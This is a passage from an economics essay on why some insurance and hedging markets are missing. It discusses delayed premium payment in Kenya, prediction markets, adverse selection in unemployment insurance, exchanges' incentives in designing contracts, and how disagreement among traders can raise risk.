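The harvest was 14 to 16 months away. Delaying the premium had the largest effect on the poorest farmers, who had the most to gain from insurance and found it hardest to pay early.

Casaburi and Willis ran two smaller experiments, with 120 farmers each, to find the cause. In one, some farmers received enough cash to cover the premium shortly before they were offered the insurance. This raised up-front purchases by 20 percentage points, but far fewer farmers bought than when they could pay at harvest, so most farmers considered other uses for the money more urgent. In the other, farmers chose between free insurance and its price in cash. About half chose the insurance when they would receive their choice immediately, compared with 72% when they would receive it a month later. The researchers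 conclude that farmers give extra weight to money they can have right now.

Payment at harvest works only if the farmer pays, and a farmer could avoid the premium by illegally selling the cane to another buyer. Before the harvest, the company ran into financial trouble and temporarily closed its factory, and 52% of the farmers sold elsewhere, compared with at most 12% in earlier years. Insured farmers were no more likely to do this than the others, but an insurer that depended on their premiums would have collected fewer than half of them. If farmers had seen the trouble coming, they would also have had a good reason not to pay in advance. Casaburi and Willis doubt that this explains much, because a 30% discount barely affected insurance sales, and farmers who distrusted the company responded to delayed payment much as those who trusted it did.

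Letting people pay later has also raised sales elsewhere, though by less. *Delayed premium payment, insurance adoption, and household investment in rural China* (Liu, Chen and Hill, 2020) reports a trial in which it roughly tripled the number of buyers. But it can't sell a product that people don't want. Casaburi and Willis cite a health insurance scheme in India that sold poorly even though customers could pay in instalments, possibly because they expected trouble with their claims.

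Demand can also depend on what the policy covers. *See it grow* (2025), a trial in seven Kenyan counties, compared two subsidised policies, one that paid according to a weather index and one that paid for damage visible in smartphone pictures of the farmer's own crop. Many more farmers bought the second, which has much less basis risk.

### Paying for protection that usually returns nothing

Most insurance pays nothing in most years, so people may come to feel that they are wasting money. Cole and colleagues tested one version of this idea in Gujarat. Some households watched a video saying that the policy would have paid out in about two of the previous ten years, and others heard that it would not have paid out in about eight of them. The two groups bought about equally often. Both had learned that the policy usually paid nothing, so this shows only that the wording didn't matter. The Kenyan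 result is stronger evidence against the idea, because nearly three-quarters of those sugar cane farmers agreed to pay for cover even though their crops rarely fail.

Retired people seem more reluctant. A contract that turns savings into a monthly income for life protects them against outliving their money, but they have to give up a large sum to get it and may die before getting much of it back. The Hamilton Project describes a proposal to pay all retiring workers a monthly income for a two-year trial, in the expectation that many would then keep it. If they did, it would be hard to tell whether they had learned to value the income or just hadn't got round to cancelling it.

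Many people will pay for something that usually returns nothing if it is exciting. Kalshi, an American exchange for event contracts, sells parlays, which pay only if several events all happen. Tupikova (2026) reports in *Kalshi's $3bn Saturday* that long-shot parlays made up 38% of the exchange's $3 billion of trading on one Saturday in September 2026. Customers staked just $4.1 million on them, or about a third of a cent for each dollar they could win, and bets at that price lose more than 99% of the time.

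### Savers, gamblers and sharps

Prediction markets, where people trade event contracts, would be valuable to the public if their prices gave good forecasts on important questions. In May 2024, Whitaker and Mazlish argued that few of these markets existed because of a lack of demand from three kinds of trader. Supporters used to blame regulation, but Whitaker and Mazlish pointed out that most such contracts were already legal in the United States and that betting on elections was legal in Britain.

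Savers put money into shares and bonds because they expect it to grow. In a prediction market, one trader's gain is another's loss and the exchange charges fees, so the average trader loses money. Gamblers accept that, but they want quick results. Whitaker and Mazlish found £5,190 staked on the winner of the 2024 Wimbledon tennis championship a few months in advance, and £227,421 on a minor match that was already under way. Sharps, the third group, trade to profit from better analysis. Their work is only worthwhile in a large market, since a 1% advantage in a $1 billion market earns twice as much as a 10% advantage in a $50 million one. They also need less skilled opponents. If only sharps are left, anyone offered a trade has to consider what the other side might know.

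Hedgers could trade in place of savers and gamblers, but Whitaker and Mazlish doubted that many would. A company that fears a new law usually cares about the law's effect on prices, interest rates or its shares, and it can often hedge those directly. Banks had created contracts on interest rates and inflation when customers wanted them, but had created few on political or scientific events.

Whitaker and Mazlish did not expect prediction markets to grow dramatically even without legal obstacles, but they have grown dramatically. In early 2024, only ten of Kalshi's contracts had traded more than $100,000 each. In the third quarter of 2026, Kalshi alone traded about $142 billion, according to *What We Learned About Robinhood And Prediction Markets In Q3 Earnings* (Gouker, 2026). That figure overstates the money at risk, because it counts what contracts could pay rather than what customers staked,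 and about $68 billion of it came from parlays.

Their account of what attracts traders has held up better. Hanania, in *Prediction markets need prestige*, argues that exchanges grew by offering a constant supply of bets that settle quickly (more than half of Kalshi's are on sport), while questions such as which policies help an economy grow still attract little money. Professional traders now use these exchanges too. Chernikova (2026), in *Institutional trading on Kalshi jumped 4,124% in six months*, reports that brokers are arranging some real hedges, but that nobody knows how much of the trading is hedging.

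Gamblers can make a market liquid without hedgers, but only if they want to bet on its subject. A contract on a region's income over the next ten years would be slow and dull, so the people who bet on tonight's match are unlikely to trade it.

### Unwanted or badly sold?

If the Kenyan company had offered its insurance only in the usual way, 5% of farmers would have bought it, and a 30% price cut would have seemed to confirm that the others didn't want it. Someone has to try selling a contract on terms that suit buyers before poor sales are convincing evidence that it isn't useful. Better terms wouldn't help an owner who plans to sell one house and buy another in a similar market, because that owner has little risk to hedge. They also wouldn't help if investors wanted 1% a year for protection that families value at 0.5%. But if people don't buy because they're short of cash at that time of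 year or don't know the seller, the problem is in how the contract is designed or sold.

Attempts to sell house-price contracts to the public ranged from $10 bets to securities that traded like shares, but all of them required owners to put up cash long before they sold their homes. The closest equivalent to paying at harvest is probably a shared-equity mortgage. The owner repays the lender less if the house has lost value, can pay for that protection out of the gain if its value has risen, and never has to meet a margin call. In 2008 the Hamilton Project described these mortgages as virtually nonexistent, but that was partly because American tax law favoured ordinary ones, so their rarity is only weak evidence that owners don't want them.

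## When does private information stop a contract from being offered?

A shared-equity mortgage appeals most to owners who have reason to think their house will lose value, perhaps because they have noticed damp or heard that a local factory may close. The lender knows less than they do but has to set terms that cover its losses on whoever accepts. This is adverse selection, in which a contract tends to attract the people who know it favours them, raising its price for everyone else. If the price rises far enough, nobody can sell the contract at a profit, even though most people would have paid a fair price for it.

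### How a market unravels

Suppose each person in three groups of equal size faces a possible loss of 100. The chance of the loss is 2% in the safest group, 6% in the middle group and 10% in the riskiest. Everyone will pay up to 1.3 times their own expected loss for full cover. People know which group they belong to but the insurer doesn't, so it must charge everyone the same price. It has no running costs, and competition keeps its price down to the average payout per customer.

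| Group | Expected loss | Most they will pay | Average expected loss of this group and any riskier ones |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safest | 2 | 2.6 | 6 |
| Middle | 6 | 7.8 | 8 |
| Riskiest | 10 | 13 | 10 |

If everyone buys, the price is 6. The safest group will pay at most 2.6, so it leaves. The average expected loss of the other two groups is 8, so the price rises to 8. The middle group will pay at most 7.8, so it leaves too. The insurer ends up covering only the riskiest group, at a price of 10.

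An insurer that could tell the groups apart would charge them 2, 6 and 10, and everyone would buy. One person from each group would gain 0.6, 1.8 and 3 respectively, or 5.4 in total. After unravelling, only the riskiest group still buys, so the total gain is 3. A government could recover the whole 5.4 by making everyone buy at a price of 6, but each person in the safest group would be 3.4 worse off than without insurance.

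The middle group only just leaves. If people would pay 1.4 times their expected loss instead of 1.3, it would stay, and the market would cover two-thirds of the population. The market usually disappears completely only if a few people know that their risk is very high. Suppose one person in twenty in the riskiest group is certain to suffer the loss. The others in the group then have only about a 5.3% chance of loss and will pay at most 6.8, so they leave as well. The insurer would then have to charge the full 100, and nobody gains from insurance at that price.

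### What workers know about losing their jobs

Private insurers cover fire, illness and death, but hardly any sell insurance against losing a job. Hendren (2017), in *Knowledge of Future Job Loss and Implications for Unemployment Insurance*, tested whether adverse selection could be the reason. The main data come from the Health and Retirement Study, which surveys Americans over 50 and their spouses. Workers gave the percentage chance that they would lose their job in the next twelve months, and the survey later recorded whether they had. Hendren used 26,640 answers from 3,467 households.

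About 3.1% of the workers lost their jobs involuntarily within the year. Those who had estimated a higher chance of losing their jobs did so more often, even after Hendren controlled for industry, occupation, pay, time in the job, age and other facts an insurer could check. An estimate ten percentage points higher was associated with an actual chance of job loss about 0.8 points higher. This relationship is weak, but survey answers are a noisy measure of what people know.

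Workers and their families also acted on what they knew. When a worker put the chance of losing their job above 50%, a spouse who had not been working was more likely to take a job. In a second survey, which also covers younger workers, households cut their food spending by 2.7% in the year before their main earner became unemployed, although their income had not yet fallen.

Hendren used these reactions to estimate how much more than the fair price (the average payout) workers would pay for a little extra insurance. He then estimated how much more they would have to pay to cover the cost of the higher-risk workers who would buy the same policy. The table's estimates of what workers would pay use Hendren's middle assumptions about how much people dislike risk and how readily spouses respond to wages.

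| Estimate | Percentage above the fair price |
|---|---|
| Workers would pay, judging by food spending after job loss | 20% |
| Workers would pay, judging by food spending before job loss | 58% |
| Workers would pay, judging by spouses who start work | 62% |
| Insurer needs, lower bound | 77% |
| Insurer needs, best estimate | 336% |

Hendren got the lower bound by predicting each worker's risk from the survey answer and the facts an insurer could check. Workers' knowledge must vary at least as much as these predictions, so the true cost of adverse selection is at least as high as the predictions imply. The best estimate assumes a particular pattern of errors in the answers and infers from it what people believed. It implies that roughly a tenth of workers have a very high risk, much like the few people in the example who are certain of their loss.

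For a worker with a 3% chance of losing a job, the fair price of a policy that pays $10,000 upon job loss is $300. The worker might pay about $480, but an insurer would need to charge about $1,300 on the best estimate. The lower bound on the insurer's price would be less convincing on its own, because workers would pay around 90% above the fair price under stronger assumptions about risk aversion.

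The usual ways of screening out bad risks don't seem to help much. Making buyers wait six months before they can claim reduces the lower bound only from 77% to 58%. Selling only to people who have held their job for at least five years raises it to 110%. These workers rarely lose their jobs, so even a few who know they will soon lose theirs add a lot to the average cost.

Two companies have tried to sell private unemployment insurance. PayCheck Guardian began in 2008 and stopped in 2009. Industry consultants blamed this on customers knowing more about their own situation than the insurer did, though the recession would have hurt the company in any case. IncomeAssure later sold policies that topped up government benefits to half of a worker's pay. Hendren roughly estimates that its prices were more than six times the fair cost.

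Hendren's estimates assume that workers judge their own risk correctly on average, but the workers surveyed put their chance of losing their job at 15.7% on average, five times the actual rate. Hendren treats this as survey error, which is common with rare events. If workers really were that pessimistic, many would pay what an insurer needs. Hendren says they would have to overestimate their risk by 5.7 times before a market could exist, but the paper's formula seems to give about 2.5 (4.3 divided by 1.75), because someone who would pay 1.75 times the fair price has to become willing to pay 4.3 times. So the conclusion depends more on the high answers being survey error than the paper suggests.

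Another popular explanation is moral hazard, the tendency of insured people to take less care to avoid a loss. Hendren argues that moral hazard can't eliminate a market by itself. A policy that paid a few dollars would hardly change how anyone behaved at work, yet workers would value it at more than it cost. Moral hazard can keep policies small, perhaps too small to cover the fixed costs of selling them. Adverse selection affects even the smallest policy, because the people who want it are already worse risks than average.

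### Selling a share of future income

College is a risky investment, and an ordinary student loan leaves the risk with the student. In 1955 Milton Friedman suggested that investors could instead pay for someone's education in return for a share of their later earnings, so a graduate with a low income would repay little.

Suppose an investor offers $10,000 for 2% of a student's earnings over ten years. A student who expects to earn $800,000 would repay $16,000, and one who expects to earn $300,000 would repay $6,000. The higher earner has good reason to take an ordinary loan instead, while the lower earner has good reason to accept the offer. If the investor then asks for a larger share, the remaining students who expect to earn the most also drop out.

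Herbst and Hendren (2021), in *Opportunity Unraveled*, applied the job-loss study's approach to these contracts by comparing what American students said in a survey about their futures with what later happened to them. The students knew a good deal about their future earnings that an investor could not have predicted from their observable characteristics. They also knew more than an investor could have predicted about whether they would stay in college, find work and repay their loans. A loan that the lender cancels if the student drops out or can't find work would therefore have the same problem as a contract for a share of earnings.

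Herbst and Hendren estimate that a typical student would have to expect to repay $1.64, in present value, for each dollar received. Students would owe less after a bad start, but Herbst and Hendren estimate that they would still refuse these terms and that the market unravels. They also find large gains from a government subsidy that would open the market, so the contracts could be useful even though no investor can profit from them.

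### Public indices avoid the problem, at a cost

A contract on a public index pays the same amount to everyone who holds it. If people from all three groups in the earlier example each bought a contract that paid 100 when national income fell, the insurer would expect to pay the same amount on each one. A farmer with poor soil collects no more from rainfall insurance than a neighbour with good soil. So the seller doesn't need to know anything about the buyer, and the buyer can't make a payout more likely by being careless.

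The drawback is basis risk, which can be very large. Hendren found that differences between good and bad years explained only 0.19% of the variation in whether a worker lost a job. Most job losses happen for reasons that don't show up in any national statistic, so a contract tied to the national unemployment rate would remove almost none of a worker's risk of losing a job. The contract might be worth somewhat more than the 0.19% figure implies, because people who lose their jobs in a recession also take longer to find new ones.

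Adverse selection can also return when skilled forecasters trade against a market maker, which may then widen its spread, or when a government that issues GDP-linked debt knows more than investors about future growth. These problems should be easier to deal with than the private information that millions of workers have about their own jobs, because they involve only a few experts or a single issuer.

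### When the seller knows more about the index

Lenders could easily link mortgage payments to a local house-price index, but they rarely do. In *The Insurance is the Lemon*, Hartman-Glaser and Hébert (2019) suggest that borrowers may be right to be suspicious of such an offer. In their model, only the lender knows how closely the index follows the risk the borrower wants to insure, though it has no special knowledge of where the index is heading.

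In their example, a borrower needs a loan, which we can set at $300. Good and bad times are equally likely. An extra dollar is worth 50 cents to the borrower in good times and $1.50 in bad times. The difference is smaller for the lender, who values an extra dollar at 75 cents in good times and $1.25 in bad times. An ordinary loan requires the borrower to repay $300 in either case. An indexed loan requires the borrower to repay $800 if the index indicates good times and nothing if it indicates bad times.

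The index either tracks the borrower's fortunes perfectly or is unrelated to them. If it tracks them perfectly, the borrower pays the $800 only in good times. The payment then costs the borrower ½ × $800 × 0.5 = $200 and is worth ½ × $800 × 0.75 = $300 to the lender. If the index is unrelated, the payment is as likely to fall due in bad times as in good ones, and each side values it at $400.

| | Ordinary loan | Indexed loan, perfect index | Indexed loan, useless index |
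|---|---|---|---|
| Cost to the borrower | $300 | $200 | $400 |
| Value to the lender | $300 | $300 | $400 |

An indexed loan saves the borrower $100 and lets the lender break even if the index is perfect, but if the index is useless, the lender makes $100 by charging for insurance it doesn't provide. When every other lender offers ordinary loans, a lender therefore gains more from offering an indexed loan if the index is useless. The borrower has reason to suspect this, and should refuse the loan if the index seems less than 50% likely to be perfect. So no lender gains by being the first to offer a good indexed loan.

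The same model has a better outcome, in which all lenders offer indexed loans when the index is good and ordinary loans when it isn't. Borrowers can then judge the index from the offers, because a dishonest lender's offer would differ from the others. As in Pagano's model of trading, either outcome can persist once people expect it. Hartman-Glaser and Hébert show that, under their assumptions, the outcome without indexed loans can't occur if everyone knows the index tracks the risk perfectly.

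The paper is theoretical, so it doesn't measure how much more lenders know. A lender with thousands of loans could plausibly know more than a family that has owned one house. The paper mentions that Stanford University lends to its faculty and shares in the change in their houses' value, and professors may trust their employer more than they would trust a bank. The effect of trust on sales of rainfall insurance in Andhra Pradesh also fits the theory. But Stanford may simply offer generous terms, and the Indian farmers may have worried about whether the insurer would pay. If doubt about the index is the main obstacle, independent figures on how well it has matched the prices of individual houses might be a fairly cheap remedy.

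### Information that arrives before people can insure

In 1971 the economist Jack Hirshleifer showed that information can destroy insurance even when everyone receives it at the same time. Suppose Anna and Ben farm on opposite banks of a river. Each normally earns $100,000 a year, but this year the river will flood one of the farms and cost its owner $40,000. Each farm is equally likely to flood. If Anna and Ben agree to split the loss, both will have $80,000 for certain.

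Suppose a free and perfectly accurate forecast shows, before Anna and Ben sign, that Ben's farm will flood. Anna no longer has a reason to sign, so she ends the year with $100,000 and Ben with $60,000. Before the forecast, each had an even chance of either result, and both would have preferred the certain $80,000. In the mean-variance model used earlier, with γ at 3, each would have paid up to $7,500 to be able to insure, so each would also have paid to delay the forecast.

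The same forecast would do no harm if it came after they had signed. It could even help, because Ben might move his machinery to higher ground. An early forecast can also be worth having if it prevents enough damage to make up for the lost insurance. Hirshleifer's point applies most strongly to information that reveals who will lose but doesn't help them reduce the loss.

House-price futures have a version of this problem because owners can't use them to insure against a fall that everybody already expects. Better forecasts, including those made by AI, could leave less risk to insure unless people sign contracts earlier.

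Signing contracts earlier could also reduce adverse selection. Hendren estimates that workers already have about 20% of the information about a job loss one year ahead, but only about 9% two years ahead. An insurer that signed people up several years in advance would face fewer buyers who already knew they were likely to lose their jobs. But workers who later learned that their jobs were safe would want to stop paying, just as many Kenyan farmers sold their cane elsewhere and avoided paying their premiums. Such a long contract works only if the insurer can hold people to it, or if they pay most of the price at the start.

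### Which missing markets this explains

Private information explains well why there is no insurance against a particular person's job loss or low earnings. It probably also helps to explain why nobody insures the sale price of a single house, since the owner knows its faults and can neglect repairs. Hendren's earlier work on life, disability and long-term care insurance also supports this explanation. It found no clear sign of private information among people whom insurers would accept, but those rejected because of an existing condition would have had to pay 42% to 83% above the fair price to cover the worse risks among them, compared with 336% for job loss.

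Adverse selection among buyers can't explain the low trade in futures on consumer prices and city-wide house prices, or the absence of claims on national income, because no buyer's personal circumstances affect what these contracts pay. Doubts about the index might have discouraged some homeowners, but they are less likely to have deterred pension funds and banks, which can check an index themselves.

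A designer can try to combine the two approaches. The sugar cane policy in Kenya paid only if both the farmer's own plot and the surrounding field did badly. Farmers therefore gained less from knowing that their own plot was likely to do badly, and the policy still matched their losses better than one based on the field alone.

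## Do exchanges and banks build what pays instead of what is useful?

A policy like the one for Kenyan sugar cane farmers takes a lot of work to design, and an intermediary will do that work only if it expects to earn money from it. Its earnings depend on how much people trade or how much they will overpay, and only indirectly on how much risk moves to people who can bear it better.

An exchange charges a small fee each time a contract changes hands. Gorham and Kundu report that CME Group, which handled over 95% of American futures trading by 2012, got 82.7% of its revenue from 2008 to 2010 from fees for trading and clearing (guaranteeing that both sides pay). Before exchanges became ordinary companies, their members owned them and earned commissions on trades, so volume mattered then too. A market maker earns the spread, the difference between the prices at which it buys and sells. A bank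 that sells a product to households earns a mark-up, the difference between the price and the cost of providing it.

None of these earnings captures the full benefit of a contract. If a traded price for Northern income helps a firm decide where to build, the firm can usually look up yesterday's price for free, though exchanges charge for live prices.

### The busiest contract and the best hedge

A contract may be heavily traded because it is useful, so an exchange that wants volume could still choose a useful contract. Duffie and Jackson (1989), in *Optimal Innovation of Futures Contracts*, modelled exchanges that design contracts to attract as much trading as possible from people with mean-variance preferences. They found that an exchange with no rivals picks an efficient contract, meaning that no other choice could help one trader without hurting another.

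The result makes sense because people trade more of a contract that hedges them better. Suppose two contracts have equally variable payments, but one has a correlation of 0.9 with a hedger's risk and the other 0.6. If trading is free, the hedger's best position is proportional to the correlation, so they trade 50% more of the first contract. That contract removes 81% of the variance, compared with 36% for the second.

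Volume is an awkward goal, though, because an exchange can double the number of contracts traded by halving their size. In *Speculative Securities*, Marín and Rahi (1997) therefore studied an exchange that chooses both the contract and the fee to earn the most revenue. They asked whether it would add a gamble to a hedging contract, in the form of a random payment that is unrelated to anyone's income and that one trader knows more about than the other. The gamble makes the contract a worse hedge and discourages the less informed trader. But it can also help both traders by making it harder to infer from prices the kind of information that ruined Anna and Ben's flood insurance.

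In Marín and Rahi's model, an exchange that earns its money from trading fees allows too little speculation, because it never adds the gamble even when every trader would be better off with it. If it charged a flat membership fee instead, it would add the gamble in some of those cases, because it could then collect part of the traders' gain.

Duffie and Jackson's favourable result can fail when exchanges compete. *A Theory of the Evolution of Derivatives Markets* suggests one reason: an exchange has to balance how well a contract hedges with how different it is from what rivals offer, so it may choose a worse hedge because fewer competitors sell anything similar. But competition can also make contracts safer. In Santos and Scheinkman's *Competition Among Exchanges*, competing exchanges that can observe their traders' creditworthiness demand the right amount of margin, while a monopolist would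 demand too little.

Duffie and Jackson's result can also fail when trading continues over several periods, because the exchange then profits from contracts that people trade repeatedly. Suppose an exchange charges each trader $1 per trade. It could offer the income swap between North and South to 10,000 households in each region, who trade once a year and gain $375 each. It could instead offer a bet that 1,000 people trade on each of 250 days.

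| | Income swap | Daily bet |
|---|---|---|
| Traders | 20,000 | 1,000 |
| Trades per person each year | 1 | 250 |
| Exchange's yearly fees | $20,000 | $250,000 |
| Yearly benefit from sharing risk | $7.5 million | None |

Bettors can win only what other bettors lose, so as a group they make no money from the bet. Even if each of them gets $500 worth of fun from it every year, the bet is worth a total of $500,000 a year to them, a fifteenth of what the swap is worth to the households. Yet the exchange earns more than twelve times as much from the bet as from the swap.

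An exchange could solve this problem by charging more for the swap. At $12.50 per household it would earn the same $250,000, and each household would still keep more than $360 of its gain. But it can charge that much only if no one else offers the same contract for less.

### What happens when rivals copy

The terms of a futures contract are public, and a rival exchange can usually list a nearly identical contract. Futures on share indices are an exception, because index publishers often license an index to a single exchange. As Gorham and Kundu point out, any exchange can list corn futures, but only CME Group can list futures on the S&P 500.

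The first exchange to offer a contract may have to pay for research, an index and years of explaining the product to customers. A rival that follows can avoid much of that expense. Suppose the income swap costs $200,000 to develop. At $12.50 per household, the exchange recovers its money within a year. If a rival pushes the fee down to $2, revenue falls to $40,000 a year and recovery takes five years, not counting running costs.

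In practice, innovators often do well despite imitation. Silber's study of futures from the 1960s and 1970s found that original contracts were about 50% more successful than copies. Traders also don't want to leave a busy market for an empty one, which protects established markets. Gorham and Kundu estimate that the Chicago Mercantile Exchange would be only 1% of its size if it had stopped listing new products in the early 1970s. The New York Mercantile Exchange lost its main product in 1976, when traders defaulted on contracts for Maine potatoes, and recovered by launching heating oil futures.

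Investment banks face even faster copying when they invent new kinds of securities for companies to issue. Peter Tufano examined 58 of these innovations in *Financial Innovation and First-Mover Advantages* (1989). He found that the inventors didn't charge higher fees while they had the market to themselves, and later charged less than their imitators. But they won a larger share of the business, and their advantage seems to have come from lower costs.

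Herrera and Schroth reached a different conclusion about the fees. In their data on new securities since 1985, innovators charged more than imitators, although the gap narrowed as companies issued more of each security. They attribute the innovators' advantage to greater expertise. Schroth (2003) also found that, other things being equal, companies preferred the innovator's version, but this preference faded over time, and did so faster for later products in a series.

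The rewards for innovating may not have been large. Carow's *New corporate financial securities of the 70's and 80's* found no significant change in banks' share prices when they announced the first issue of a new security. This is weak evidence, because one product would have to be extremely profitable to move a large bank's share price. Bhattacharyya and Nanda's *Client Discretion, Switching Costs, and Financial Innovation* argues that banks with a large market share have more reason to innovate, presumably because they can sell a new product to more clients before others catch up.

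Copying therefore reduces the reward for invention but doesn't remove it. Tufano's evidence is most relevant to products that sell immediately, because a head start of a few months is worth a lot for them. It is less relevant to a contract on house prices or national income, which might take years to attract many users, as the Chicago currency futures did. An exchange that waits years for users has no guarantee that it, rather than an imitator, will profit.

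Weak rewards can't explain every failure. The Chicago Mercantile Exchange listed house-price futures, and listing a contract is now cheap. Weak rewards better explain why nobody then paid several dealers to keep quoting good prices for years.

### Products designed to sell

Banks and pension funds can usually work out what a product is worth, but households often can't. *The Dark Side of Financial Innovation* (2011), by Brian Henderson and Neil Pearson, estimates how much this costs buyers. They studied 64 issues of a structured note, a kind of bond whose payments depend on something else, in this case one company's share price. The buyer received generous interest for a little over a year and then the shares, but the bank could end the deal early if the shares did well.

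Henderson and Pearson used standard methods for pricing options and found that the notes sold, on average, for almost 8% more than they were worth. At that mark-up, a family that paid $10,000 got notes worth about $9,260. Under reasonable assumptions about the shares, the expected return on the notes was slightly below zero, so a savings account would have been a better investment and carried no risk. The notes had no tax advantage and were no easier to sell than the alternatives. The study covers only one type of note. Modest errors in the pricing method wouldn't eliminate a mark-up this large.

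Claire Célérier and Boris Vallée studied a much larger market in *Catering to Investors Through Security Design* (2017). They analysed descriptions of 55,000 structured products that banks sold to European households between 2002 and 2010. They measured complexity partly by counting the features that determined each payment, and recorded the headline rate, which is the return a buyer gets if everything goes well.

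As interest rates fell, banks kept their advertised rates high by selling more complex and riskier products. Suppose a safe deposit pays 2%. A bank can advertise 8% on a product that pays it only if a share index stays above a certain level. The buyer loses money if the index falls far enough. Products with higher advertised rates tended to be more complex, earned the banks larger mark-ups and performed worse. Banks with poorer customers were more likely to sell them. Some buyers may have wanted the extra risk, but that doesn't explain why they paid larger mark-ups for it.

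Fund companies also design products around what attracts attention. *Competition for Attention in the ETF Space* (2023), by Itzhak Ben-David, Francesco Franzoni, Byungwook Kim and Rabih Moussawi, covers American exchange-traded funds from 1993 to 2019. These funds are baskets of shares that people can trade like a single share. The early ones held shares in a broad range of companies and charged low fees, but later ones often followed a fashionable theme and charged more. By 2019 these specialised funds held about 18% of the industry's assets and earned about 36% of its fees.

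Specialised funds lost about 30% over their first five years after adjusting for risk. Companies launched the funds when the shares in them were already popular and overpriced, and the shares then did badly. Most of the money that buyers lost went to the people who had sold the overpriced shares, and the fund companies collected only a small part of it in fees. People might accept a low return on a fund they bought as a hedge, but Ben-David and colleagues found that this didn't explain the losses.

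But the same industry also created cheap, broad funds that let millions of people spread their risks. A buyer can compare two funds that follow the same index by looking at their fees, so sellers can't easily overcharge. Two structured notes with different conditions are much harder to compare.

### When people disagree about the future

A new contract can increase risk even if nobody overpays for it. In *Speculation and Risk Sharing with New Financial Assets*, Simsek (2011) considers traders who hold different opinions and keep them even when they learn that others disagree. Each uses contracts both to hedge and to bet. Simsek divides the average variance of their wealth into the part that would remain if everyone agreed and the part that comes from betting. Adding a contract never increases the first part or reduces the second.

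This holds even if everyone agrees about the new contract. Suppose one trader expects the Swiss franc to gain 1% and another expects it to lose 1%. The franc varies by 10% a year, and its correlation with the euro is 0.9. If γ is 3, each trader bets a third of their wealth, one on the franc and the other against it, which makes their wealth vary by about 3.3% a year.

Suppose they can also trade a contract on the euro, which both expect to stay level. By taking the opposite position in the euro, each removes 81% of the variance of their franc bet. This makes the bet so much safer that both increase it to about 175% of their wealth, and their wealth then varies by about 7.6%. They use the euro contract only for protection, but it more than doubles the risk they carry. Simsek calls this the "hedge-more/bet-more effect".

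Simsek then tested contracts on national income, the kind of market Shiller had long wanted. In 2001 Athanasoulis and Shiller had worked out which contracts would best share risk among the G7 countries. The most valuable was close to an income swap between the United States and Japan, and the next resembled one between Japan and continental Europe. If everyone agrees about future growth, these two contracts reduce the average standard deviation of consumption growth from 2.46% to 2.21%, and a full set of contracts reduces it to 2.13%.

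Very little disagreement is enough to reverse this. Simsek measures disagreement as the spread of people's forecasts of a country's income growth, as a percentage of how much growth itself varies. At 2%, where forecasts typically differ by about 0.05 percentage points, the contracts raise average risk above its starting level. In a survey of professional forecasters by the Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia, the figure for American growth was about 25%.

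The threshold is low because there is little risk to share. Measured by variance, a full set of contracts removes a risk with a standard deviation of 1.24% of income. In the model, the risk someone takes on by betting equals the return they expect per unit of risk, divided by γ. With γ at 3, betting cancels the whole benefit if people expect a return of only 3.72% of the risk they take. By the same formula, someone as far from the average opinion as a typical forecaster would add a risk of about 8% of income with a single contract on American growth, more than three times the risk they had at the start.

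Simsek acknowledges that the survey probably overstates the disagreement that matters, because some forecasters would change their minds if they knew what the others knew. But sharing that knowledge would have to remove more than nine-tenths of the disagreement to bring it below 2%. Even if risk aversion (γ) is 50, which most economists consider implausibly high, two contracts leave average risk roughly unchanged at the survey's level of disagreement, and more contracts increase it.

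A more serious objection is that everyone in the model bets on their opinions, while most real households would never trade a contract on GDP. The average also hides large differences between people. With two contracts, the standard deviation of yearly consumption for an American with average opinions falls from $364 to $315, in 1985 dollars. For an American who is optimistic about the United States, it falls only to $361, and with a full set of contracts it rises to $403. If the pension funds and insurers that Athanasoulis and colleagues had in mind followed a fixed rule instead of their own forecasts, their customers could get most of the protection while other people gambled.

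### Which contracts would a builder choose?

Simsek also lets a market maker decide which contracts to create. The market maker charges each trader a fee equal to the trader's entire expected gain. If traders agree, it chooses the same contracts as Athanasoulis and Shiller, so the most profitable contracts are also the most useful. When disagreement is 2%, it instead chooses a swap between the United States and Canada and another between Britain and France.

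According to the estimates Simsek uses, these are the two pairs of G7 countries whose incomes move most closely together, so swapping their incomes shares little risk. But the American swap is ideal for someone who thinks the United States will do better than expected and has no strong opinion about Canada. Anything that affects both countries cancels out, leaving a purer bet on the United States. The exact pairs depend on two assumptions that Simsek describes as somewhat arbitrary: that people disagree equally about every country, and that their opinions about different countries are unrelated.

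Marín and Rahi reached the opposite conclusion about builders because their traders start with the same beliefs and learn from prices. A trader in their model treats an offer as a sign that the other side may know something, while Simsek's traders think the other side is wrong. The rapid growth of sports contracts is easier to explain with Simsek's assumption, or with the fun of gambling, than by assuming that all traders are this cautious about offers.

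It is hard to say how much harm this betting does. The traders bear more risk without earning more in total. Yet each expects to earn enough to justify the risk, so by their own beliefs nobody is worse off, though they can't all be right. There is more reason for concern if the traders are banks, because other people may have to pay when a bank fails. Disagreement may fade as people observe what a contract pays, so a new market could be most dangerous in its early years. In a short companion paper, Simsek shows that lower trading costs can also raise risk when people disagree strongly.

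### How a new market can hurt everyone

Hart proved in 1975 that adding a single security can leave everyone worse off, even without disagreement or overcharging. His proof relies on ordinary prices already providing some insurance. Suppose a region's farmers harvest and sell 100 tonnes at $1,000 a tonne in a good year, and 50 tonnes at $2,000 a tonne in a bad year. They earn $100,000 either way.

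Now suppose a new security gives their customers more money to spend in good years and less in bad ones. The price might become $1,100 in good years and $1,800 in bad ones, so the farmers earn $110,000 or $90,000 and face a risk they didn't have before. The customers ignore this effect when they buy the security, because no single customer changes the price of food. In the economy Hart constructed, side effects like this are large enough to outweigh what each person gains from the new market.

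Hart's result holds only if markets remain incomplete after the new one opens and prices can change after people have traded the security. Hart did not estimate how often a new market does harm. David Cass and Alessandro Citanna showed in 1998 that when enough markets are missing, there is usually some new security that would make everyone better off and another that would make everyone worse off. A builder who looks only at expected fees has no reason to check which kind it has designed.

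### Do hedgers need speculators?

Exchanges have a good answer to much of this criticism. Hedgers who want to sell rarely arrive when other hedgers want to buy, and both want to know they can get out later at a fair price. Rausser and Bryant argue that a market therefore needs either an official market maker or short-term speculators, who earn very little on each trade and need a steady flow of orders. They complain that academics who propose new contracts tend to forget this. Rausser and Bryant's own standard for judging proposals is close to one suggested by the economist Lester Telser, that a market with enough trading to survive provides the foundation for benefits to society.

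Speculators can make hedging cheaper. In the earlier example of 1,000 firms, hedging is worth $100 to each firm, and those who trade split a $30,000 cost equally. Suppose only 100 firms want to hedge. On their own they would pay $300 each, so none would trade. If 900 speculators join them, the cost falls to $30 each and every hedger gains $70.

But the speculators pay most of the trading costs, which total $30,000, and the hedging is worth only $10,000. The market is worth having only if the speculators' enjoyment and the information in its prices are together worth at least another $20,000. Who the speculators are also matters, because experts widen the spread in Glosten and Milgrom's model.

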